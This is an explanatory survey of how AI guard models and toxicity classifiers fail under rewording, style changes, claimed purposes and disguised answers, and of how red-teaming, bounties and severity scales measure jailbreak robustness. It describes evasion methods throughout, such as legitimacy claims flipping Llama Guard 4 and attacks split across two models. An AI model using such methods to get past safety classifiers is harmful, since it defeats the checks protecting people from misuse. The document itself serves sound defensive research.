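*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, February 2017) showed that Perspective, Jigsaw's newly launched toxicity-scoring service, could give low scores to misspelled insults and high scores to negated ones. The paper tested nine insulting phrases from the service's demonstration page, which had an average toxicity score of 85 percent. Small spelling changes that left the insults readable cut the average to 14 percent. Adding "not", which turned most of the insults into denials, cut it only to 76 percent.

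The researchers kept trying misspellings until the score fell, so their nine examples show that misspelling a phrase can change the filter's decision, but not how often it does. They suggested running a spelling checker before the filter, but warned that this might increase false alarms.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers. Typing errors and added harmless words misled all of them to some degree, and training on altered examples only partly helped. Harmless sentences could also score as toxic. When the researchers added a swear word to "You are great", Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. The HateCheck results showed that Perspective had largely stopped making this mistake by 2020.

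The same study suggests that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to their training datasets. The six that sorted posts into two classes had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.86 on the kind of data they were trained on, and 0.11 to 0.51 on other datasets. One of them was unusually accurate at classifying rude posts as not hateful, apparently because more than 40 percent of the words in those posts were unknown to it and it associated unknown words with harmless text.

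Errors on negation have proved harder to fix than errors on swearing. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, report that Perspective had not improved significantly on negated insults since 2017. One of their remedies finds the words that "not" applies to and replaces their toxicity score s with 1 − s. This rule handles "you are not an idiot", but it could wrongly clear "you are not just an idiot", where "not just" introduces a worse insult.

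### Measuring flips with sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos, who work at Qualcomm, measured flips in modern guard models by rewording the answers the models check, not the users' requests. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, answer prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate. The same model then rewrote each answer several times and judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning. The researchers discarded the rewrites it rejected.

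They scored each set with six guard models: a large and a small version each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Their main measure, the label flip rate, is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. It rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5 percent chance of flipping, a set of ten would contain at least one flip about 40 percent of the time.

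The rate depended heavily on the original score.

| Score of the original answer | Answers with at least one flip, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | 36% to 75% |

The first row is reassuring for harmless users, because ordinary rewording almost never turned a confidently safe answer into a blocked one. The last row is more worrying, because many answers that a guard model confidently flagged had a reworded version that it would have let through. Some of those percentages are exactly 50, 60 or 75, which suggests that they may come from very few answers.

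If a guardrail gives different verdicts on two texts that mean the same, at least one verdict is wrong, but the flip does not show which. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studied how guardrails react when developers add retrieved documents to a conversation. The model outputs in the study had no safety labels to show which verdicts were right, so the researchers read 150 flips by hand to see whether safety had suffered.

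### Training for equal scores

To reduce flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer the same score. The method is self-supervised, which means that it needs no human labels. The guard model first scores the n versions in a set, giving p₁ to pₙ. An algorithm picks one target score, p̂, from these, and training then reduces the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + |p₂ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

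A few extreme scores can distort the mean, so the researchers use a percentile as the target instead. They convert the scores to logits and check whether a few versions score far above or below the rest. If a few look much safer than the others, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

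Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.52, so training towards it would teach the model to classify all five as safe. The 25th percentile is 0.25, so the researchers' method would teach it to classify all five as unsafe. A guard model that classified everything as safe would never flip. In the researchers' tests, training towards the mean often produced the fewest flips, but it pushed scores upwards and reduced accuracy.

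The next table shows the results of the researchers' preferred method. The average flip rate weights the three groups of original scores equally, whatever their size. The accuracy and calibration figures come from BeaverTails, a separate collection of answers with human safety labels. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

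| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, large | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.26 → 0.18 |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian, large | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian, small | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma, large | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.44 |
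| ShieldGemma, small | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.42 |

Flips fell by about 58 percent on average. Accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average; the paper's figure of about 2.5 percent is relative to each model's starting accuracy. Calibration improved for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma but worsened for both versions of Granite Guardian, which had started with the best calibration. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy, since the small version of ShieldGemma rarely flipped after training but still got more than half of the BeaverTails answers wrong.

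The researchers also tried temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration that divides every logit by the same positive number. This cannot change a logit's sign, so at a threshold of 0.5 every verdict stays the same. ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers fell from 50 to 3 percent only because the scaling changed which answers counted as ambiguous.

### Flips when the content is identical

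Paraphrase tests have a weakness, which is that the rewrite may change the meaning. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by leaving the content unchanged and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it. They did this with 600 replies from older chat models, half of them harmful and half refusals, and compared the verdicts of eight automatic judges, including two guard models. To separate real effects from chance, they also measured, for most of the judges, how often the verdict changed on identical text.

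Most judges' verdicts hardly changed, but adding a claim of legitimate purpose changed Llama Guard 4's verdict from unsafe to safe on 12.3 percent of the harmful replies it had originally caught. Nearly all of these flips recurred in every repeat of the test. They were most common for replies about privacy and disinformation, and none occurred for malware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never flipped on more than 1.2 percent of replies, which is within its normal variation. Text that made refusals sound dangerous changed either guard model's verdict from safe to unsafe on at most 1.2 percent of those refusals.

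Another result suggests that simply changing the instructions can help general language models used as judges. GPT-4o-mini wrongly cleared 19.9 percent of harmful replies when the added text was a token refusal. When instructed to ignore tone and grade only the usable harmful content, it cleared 1.7 percent. The original instructions already included a warning about replies that refuse and then comply, so the wording of the instructions mattered as well as their content.

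*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found a similar weakness in guard models from six families, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Developers often train these models on answers from safety-trained chatbots. If nearly all refusals in that data are labelled "safe", a guard model can learn to treat refusal language as proof of safety. Suppressing this shortcut reduced the average flip rate across seven guard models from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, with little effect on their ability to recognise real refusals.

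Restyling an answer can also increase false positives. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite answers in several styles that barely affected human judgements. A storytelling style raised Llama Guard's false positive rate by 6 percentage points, while other judge models missed harmful answers more often in that style. Rewriting answers as bullet points slightly improved every judge model's accuracy.

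Most guard models read a text and predict its label. LLaDA-Guard, from *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), instead learns to estimate how well each label would explain the text, word by word, and chooses the label that explains it better. Every word contributes to the comparison, so the model is less able to rely on one telling phrase. LLaDA-Guard had a calibration error of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3Guard, and blocked fewer harmless prompts that contained suspicious words.

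### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Training a guard model to give equal scores to a set of texts assumes that the texts mean the same thing. A paraphrase can keep the meaning even when nearly every word changes, but adding "not" can reverse it. If the set includes a negated sentence, training teaches the model to ignore the word that determines whether the text is harmful.

Pinneri and Louizos tested their automatic judge of meaning on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64 percent of the pairs the judge accepted as equivalent had a human rating of at least 4. Most of the wrongly accepted pairs were still close in meaning, with ratings between 3 and 4. Keeping only the judge's most confident decisions raised precision from 64 to 92 percent, but the judge then found fewer than 7 percent of the equivalent pairs.

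Precision was probably higher on the training sets, because most rewrites by a language model keep the meaning, while only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. Even so, some of the paper's examples are doubtful. One set pairs "Don't let anyone in" (scored 0.21 by Llama Guard) with "Prevent any unauthorized access" (scored 0.90). The second sentence is an ordinary security instruction that still lets authorised people in, so different scores may be reasonable. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, and the guard model labelled both sentences unsafe.

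Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured this danger directly in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They call a model fickle if its prediction changes when the input's meaning does not, and obstinate if its prediction stays the same when the meaning changes. They trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, then replaced words with synonyms to test for fickleness and with antonyms to test for obstinacy. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

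| Training | Fickle errors (synonyms) | Obstinate errors (antonyms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Equal verdicts for synonyms | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Synonyms close together, antonyms far apart | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Training on synonyms alone cut fickle errors by two thirds but made the model more obstinate. The balanced method reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, though it left far more fickle errors than training on synonyms alone. Overall accuracy stayed within about two points throughout. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the same conflict in image classifiers, so it is not limited to language.

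These experiments did not involve guard models, but HaloGuard, a family of input classifiers from Astroware AI, applies a similar idea to safety. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, such as a request for help with arson and a question about investigating fires. Of the 1.26 million training prompts, about 48 percent are harmless but close to the boundary with harmful ones, and another 17 percent are everyday requests.

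Across seven public test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average false positive rate of 4.3 percent and an average miss rate of 9.5 percent. Its average F1 score was higher than that of every other open guard model in the company's comparison, including much larger ones. These results fit the idea that contrasting pairs can reduce both errors, but they don't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the other training data. The error rates were also measured on fixed prompts, so they don't show how often HaloGuard's verdicts flip when a request is reworded.

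### False positives and speakers of a dialect

Consistency training could reduce or increase false positives. If the guard model scores most versions of a harmless sentence as safe, training raises the scores of the few it wrongly blocks. But if it scores most versions as unsafe, training makes it block the rest too, since there are no human labels to correct it.

Pinneri and Louizos give no false positive rate, but their accuracy and F1 scores allow an estimate of how it changed. If e is the share of all answers that a guard model got wrong and F is its F1 score for a particular label, the share to which it correctly gave that label is

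t = F × e / (2 × (1 − F))

If the F1 scores refer to the label "safe", which would fit a model that outputs a safety score, then t fell for all six guard models. Wrong blocks would then have risen by 0.5 to 3.0 percentage points, as a share of all answers, while misses would have fallen by 1.6 to 5.5 points. This would mean the training made the guard models stricter as well as more accurate, as one might expect from targets that lean towards "unsafe". If the scores refer to the label "unsafe", the directions reverse, and wrong blocks fell while misses rose.

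The researchers also tested styles that were absent from the training data: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Before training, these styles flipped between 6 and 49 percent of confidently safe answers, compared with less than 1 percent for ordinary paraphrases. After training, the rate fell for three guard models and rose for the other three, including from 19 to 27 percent for the large Granite Guardian. Confidently unsafe answers flipped less often after training in all six models, so the benefit carried over to new styles better for harmful text than for harmless text.

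Unfamiliar style therefore seems to cause some wrong blocks, so the method is relevant to dialect. Suppose a set contains eight versions of a harmless sentence in standard English, each with a safety score of 0.9, and two in African American English, each with a score of 0.4. The target would be 0.9, and training would lift the two dialect versions above the threshold. If eight versions were in the dialect and two in standard English, the target would be 0.4, and the model would learn to block all ten. Training would make the scores consistent in both cases, but it would help speakers of the dialect only in the first.

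None of these studies tested the idea on a real dialect. Pirate talk is a parody with a few stock words, while African American English has its own grammar and many speakers who could write the test sentences. Some sentences would be hard to pair with a standard English version. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur, for example, may have no equivalent that keeps its tone. A language model that misunderstands the dialect would also be a poor judge of whether two versions match.

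HaloGuard's developers instead balanced their data by language, translating both harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages so that a prompt's language would not predict its label. In the earlier invented example, a dialect spelling multiplied the odds of an "offensive" label by about 3.5. With balanced, correctly labelled examples, that factor would be 1. The approach could in principle extend to dialects, but the HaloGuard tests cover languages, not dialects.

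### What each layer can detect after a rewording

An input classifier reads only the request, so a successful rewording can remove most of the evidence it uses. The answer is harder to disguise, because a useful harmful answer still has to contain the harmful information. An output classifier or an exchange classifier may therefore catch a harmful answer even when the input classifier missed the request.

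*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) suggests how much seeing the answer helps a guard model, using 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven small open-weight models. At least 93 percent of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, so blocking every such prompt would mostly stop safe exchanges. Guard models trained to predict whether an exchange was harmful did far better when they had the answer. Their score for ranking harmful exchanges above safe ones, where 1 is perfect, reached 0.885 with the answer and was between 0.05 and 0.51 with the prompt alone.

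Most of the useful evidence appeared early in the answer, which favours checking the answer while the model is still writing it. But the figures depend on one language model's labels and on which chatbots answered. A safe answer to a malicious prompt may also reflect the chatbot's own refusal training, which an attacker will try to defeat.

Attackers can also ask the model to disguise its answer, and even an exchange classifier may not recognise the disguised answer. But the model then has to solve the problem and disguise the answer at the same time, which can make the answer worse.

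### The price of disguise

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much a model's accuracy fell under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous work. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly without an attack, 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than chance.

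The large difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce a model's performance even less. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had already found similar variation, with some attacks reducing accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 91 percent and others causing no loss. In its tests of three sizes of Llama 3.1, the more capable models did not lose less accuracy.

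Newer results from Anthropic contradict that last finding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five science benchmarks, most of them in biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7 percent. The stronger model could often answer disguised questions that the weaker one could not.

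Losses were larger on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Across all the models, GPQA Diamond results fell by 21.8 percent, compared with 12.0 percent on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. A preliminary test of a longer, agentic task showed a 40 percent loss even for a version of Opus 4.6. Disguise may therefore still hinder complicated projects more than single questions.

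Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an attack that barely reduces the model's ability is not necessarily dangerous. But the strongest automated attack in the study evaded the deployed biology classifier on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful prompts and reduced the model's ability by less than 5 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when developers argue that a system is safe, they should not assume that disguising a request makes the model's answers less useful.

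### What wording cannot show

Even a classifier that interpreted every paraphrase correctly would lack information about who wrote the text. In the secrecy message that Sabadin and colleagues describe, the same words could indicate abuse or a family surprise, depending on the sender, the recipient and their earlier conversation.

A classifier that reads only text has to give identical requests the same score. If a share q of the people who send a particular request are malicious, the error rate on that request cannot fall below the smaller of q and 1 − q, and better training cannot lower this minimum. For example, if 20 of 1,000 identical requests come from attackers, the system can either block them all, wrongly blocking 980 people, or allow them all, letting 20 attackers through. Blocking some of the requests at random produces a mixture of both errors.

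An attacker can claim the same purpose as a professional. A classifier that trusts such claims is easy to mislead, as Llama Guard 4's reaction to a claimed legitimate purpose suggests, but one that ignores them will treat a hospital toxicologist and a poisoner alike. This problem also affects HaloGuard's training pairs, because some differ in the stated purpose or framing of a request. Its developers try to limit the risk by keeping usable harmful instructions out of the harmless examples and by training on attacks that falsely claim authority.

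A user's identity matters less when the answer would be too dangerous to give to almost anyone. A classifier can recognise detailed instructions for making a nerve agent without information about who asked for them. Identity matters most for dual-use work such as penetration testing. A signed contract can show that a tester has permission, but the classifier would need some way to check that the contract is real and that the user is the person named in it.

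## How the robustness of a layered system is tested

Developers test how well a guardrail resists attack by having people or programs try to get past it, which is called red-teaming. A result such as "no jailbreak found" depends on how skilled the attackers were, how many tries they had and how much harmless traffic the system was blocking at the time.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In the simplest test, the tester sends a fixed set of prewritten attacks to the system and counts how many get through. This takes little effort, and developers can repeat it on every new version. An adaptive tester instead watches what the system blocks and changes the attack in response.

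Testing with known jailbreaks and testing with newly developed ones gave very different results for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the same launch safeguards and within a few hours developed a jailbreak that worked on single-message requests about finding and exploiting software flaws.

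One reason for the difference is that developers can train their classifiers on published attacks, so a good score may only reflect that training. Another is that the score on a fixed set of attacks is an average, while an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 999 attacks out of 1,000 always fail and one always works, the system scores 99.9 percent, but anyone who finds the working attack can bypass the system every time.

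*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that both models stopped nearly all fixed disguises in automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Most of the successful attacks adapted over many rounds. The AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack strategy can also make tests of AI monitors misleading.

Recorded attacks by skilled people are also a fixed test set. Anthropic's best linear probe let through only about 1.4 percent of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers, but those attacks were already written, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit their system to those tests.

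### How retries add up

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system stops 99.5 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to about 63 percent with 200 attempts and about 95 percent with 600, which a program can send in an afternoon.

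Repeated attempts are rarely independent. If the 0.5 percent success rate comes from one task in 200 on which every attempt works, an attacker with that task succeeds on the first try, and retrying doesn't help anyone else. An attacker who learns from each block may need far fewer than 200 tries.

Account bans limit the number of tries per account. Suppose a provider bans an account after five flagged requests. Each account then gives the attacker about a 2.5 percent chance of success, and 200 tries require 40 accounts. The attacker's main obstacle becomes getting accounts rather than sending messages, and identity checks make accounts harder to get.

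Bans also make false positives more harmful. If the system wrongly flags 5 percent of a biologist's questions, independently of one another, the biologist has a 56 percent chance of reaching five flags within 100 questions. For a user with a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, the chance is practically zero. A provider that bans accounts automatically, without anyone reviewing the flags first, would therefore lock out the harmless users it already blocks most often.

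Offline monitoring means analysing conversations after the user has received the answers, so it does little against someone who needs only one answer. It is more useful against a cyberattack that takes days, because the provider can close the account before the attacker finishes. It can also reveal a jailbreak that the live classifiers missed, which gives the developers examples for retraining.

Red-teaming results usually leave out the protection that account reviews and bans provide. In Anthropic's tests of its weapons classifiers, participants could keep attacking after repeated blocks. The company excluded participants whose queries the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, because they might not have been attacking. In ordinary use, people with refusal rates above that threshold could expect an account review or a ban.

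### Eight questions and a rubric

Anthropic tests its weapons classifiers by asking testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

Whether an answer is dangerous depends on its detail, so counting refusals would not be enough. Anthropic first has a model without safeguards answer each question. A language model uses these answers to write a rubric, a list of the key points a useful answer would contain. Other model calls then check how many of those points appear in the answer the tester obtained.

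An answer passes if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's. If the unguarded model's answer covers 16 rubric points, for example, the tester's must cover at least 8. An attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability. This standard reasonably excludes jailbreaks that produce only vague or garbled answers, but it also excludes one that fully answers only the single question an attacker cares about.

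Anthropic changed the protocol before testing its two-stage cascade and its production system. It replaced four of the questions, gave testers the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones. It also added a bonus for answers with at least 75 percent of the unguarded model's detail. These changes should have made testers more effective, which would put the newer systems at a disadvantage in a comparison with earlier ones.

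### Robustness at an equal false positive rate

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it harder to evade but also makes it block more harmless requests, so comparing systems' robustness means little unless they block about the same share of harmless requests.

Suppose system A lets through 2 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, while system B lets through 4 percent and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent. B may be the better classifier. To find out, a researcher would have to lower B's threshold until it also blocked 1 percent of harmless requests and then repeat the attacks.

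Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds using ordinary conversations from WildChat. They set the older input and output classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of these conversations, and did the same with the exchange classifier. For the cascade, they applied the 0.1 percent limit to the second stage alone. The first stage can only lower the refusal rate, so the cascade was, if anything, slightly more lenient.

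The exchange classifier and the older design had equal refusal rates on WildChat, but in live traffic the exchange classifier refused only about half as many queries. It also had fewer vulnerabilities per query. Having both fewer vulnerabilities and fewer refusals is better evidence of an improved classifier than a gain in robustness alone, although the two systems received different traffic.

### Comparing the four systems

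The researchers measure robustness by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, because some systems received far more attacks than others. The vulnerability counts are small, so much of the difference between systems could be due to chance.

The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur. If testers should find λ vulnerabilities on average, the probability that they find exactly k is

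P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the production system. A 95 percent interval for λ, the expected number found in that many queries, runs from 0.025 to 5.57. At the lower limit, the probability of finding one or more is 2.5 percent (1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025). At the upper limit, the probability of finding one or fewer is 2.5 percent (e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025). Dividing both limits by 198,000 gives a range of 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries.

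| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The oldest system's rate is almost four times the production system's, but their intervals mostly overlap. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so a direct comparison is useful. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems, 13 of them in the oldest system, which received 78 percent of the queries. If both systems were equally robust, testers would still find at least 13 of the 14 in the oldest system about 15 percent of the time.

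The ranking of the three newer systems is even less certain. If testers had found one more vulnerability in the production system, its rate would have been 10.1 per million, the highest of the three.

The result is clearer when the three newer systems are combined, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A difference at least this favourable to the newer systems would arise by chance about 4.5 percent of the time. All three check the answer together with the request, so the data moderately support that change but give almost no basis for ranking the three. If the true rates were 18.7 and 5.1 vulnerabilities per million queries, a test would need roughly 900,000 queries to each system for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

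These calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat each query as an independent chance to find a vulnerability. One talented tester may find several related weaknesses while thousands of queries from others find none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between the second and third tests.

Robustness can also be measured by how long testers take to find a jailbreak, but this measure rests on even fewer cases. In the older design, testers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. These took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates. They found one such jailbreak in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none in the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and its only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

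### What a bounty can miss

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the programme found one, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. If testers find no universal jailbreak, the result therefore shows only that one is hard for them to find under those conditions.

The same caution applies to the production system. Finding none in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per million, by the common rule that the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. That limit applies to further attacks by similar people, not to attacks by a better-equipped team.

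Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks, for example when different parts of a service applied the checks inconsistently. Testing a classifier in isolation would not reveal these bugs, so developers also have to attack the complete system that people use.

### The tests of Fable 5

For Fable 5, Anthropic tested its cybersecurity safeguards on realistic offensive tasks instead of written questions. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. It expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to fix any universal jailbreak that became public.

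A public bounty run with the security company Gray Swan tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5. By 5 June 2026, it had received about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single, simpler task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

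The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 percent on the success rate per submission in the private bounty. If tries were independent, an attacker with that success rate would have about a 26 percent chance of getting through at least once in 200 tries. Anthropic also notes that real attackers could automate their attacks through its API and return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, which participants could not do.

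In one automated test, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training tried to get the guarded model to complete short cyber tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards stopped it. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports success rates of 5.4 percent against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

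The large drop shows that Fable 5's safeguards were much harder to get past than Opus 4.8's. But Fable 5 also had a much wider safety margin, so the test did not hold false positives equal. It therefore cannot separate the effect of better classifiers from that of stricter blocking.

Outside companies had mixed results in tests run mostly against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs exploited one flaw in the Firefox browser, using a method that took five days to adapt to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. ALICE completed none of the tasks but noticed that the system blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

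### Fable 5.1 and attacks spread over two models

Anthropic ran a revised version of the automated test for Fable 5.1 in September. The system card reports that the new model was about as robust as Fable 5 and blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks. This suggests a better classifier rather than looser rules, because the rules already permitted defensive coding for Fable 5.

Contractors again found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use questions. With only 100 harmful questions tested, the true success rate on such questions could still be as high as 3 percent.

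Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and could not get a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, Trajectory Labs got one by combining material from Fable 5.1 with a less capable model's work. Fable 5.1 had mostly supplied pieces that were defensive or educational on their own, and it blocked requests that stated the real goal. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided.

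Even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would have trouble detecting an attack assembled from exchanges that are each harmless. A provider can look for suspicious combinations across one customer's conversations, but it cannot see the work done on another company's model. A test that counts only attacks completed through one model will miss attacks spread across several, but counting every contribution would include a lot of ordinary programming help.

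### Government and independent tests

The UK institute's jailbreak had early success with single-message requests. After about two more days, it sometimes allowed several harmful steps in a row but did not work reliably on long tasks. The institute called these interim results from a short test and warned against comparing them with its tests of other systems. Its work was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

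The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies.

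In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days using this technique on Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's. The lab found no universal jailbreak, but it did get some answers to single messages and made limited progress on longer tasks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic retrained them in June. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but the company did not report a success rate, the hours spent testing or a false positive rate with this verdict.

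FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared four companies' models under identical conditions in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no way to jailbreak either universally for less than about $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 both failed, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Cost is a useful measure because it combines the number of tries with the skill and computing each one requires. Attackers can choose whichever suitable model is cheapest to jailbreak, so one company's strong safeguards may just lead them to use another company's model.

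Access for government testers has become less certain. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported that the company had bypassed the British testers for the first time. Later that month, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

The institute has since published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers three OpenAI models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards to measure what the models themselves could do, so the results show how much damage a successful jailbreak might allow, but not how hard one would be to find.

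### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Reports of a jailbreak can describe very different things. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The industry had no agreed standard for settling such a dispute, whereas software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how serious a flaw is.

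In July Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
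|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
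| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain it | Months of specialist work | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. One jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a great deal but require rare prompting skill. Another could work for anyone but reveal only what is in a beginner's textbook.

The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but cannot lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is.

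Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak with the same output would rate CJS-0.

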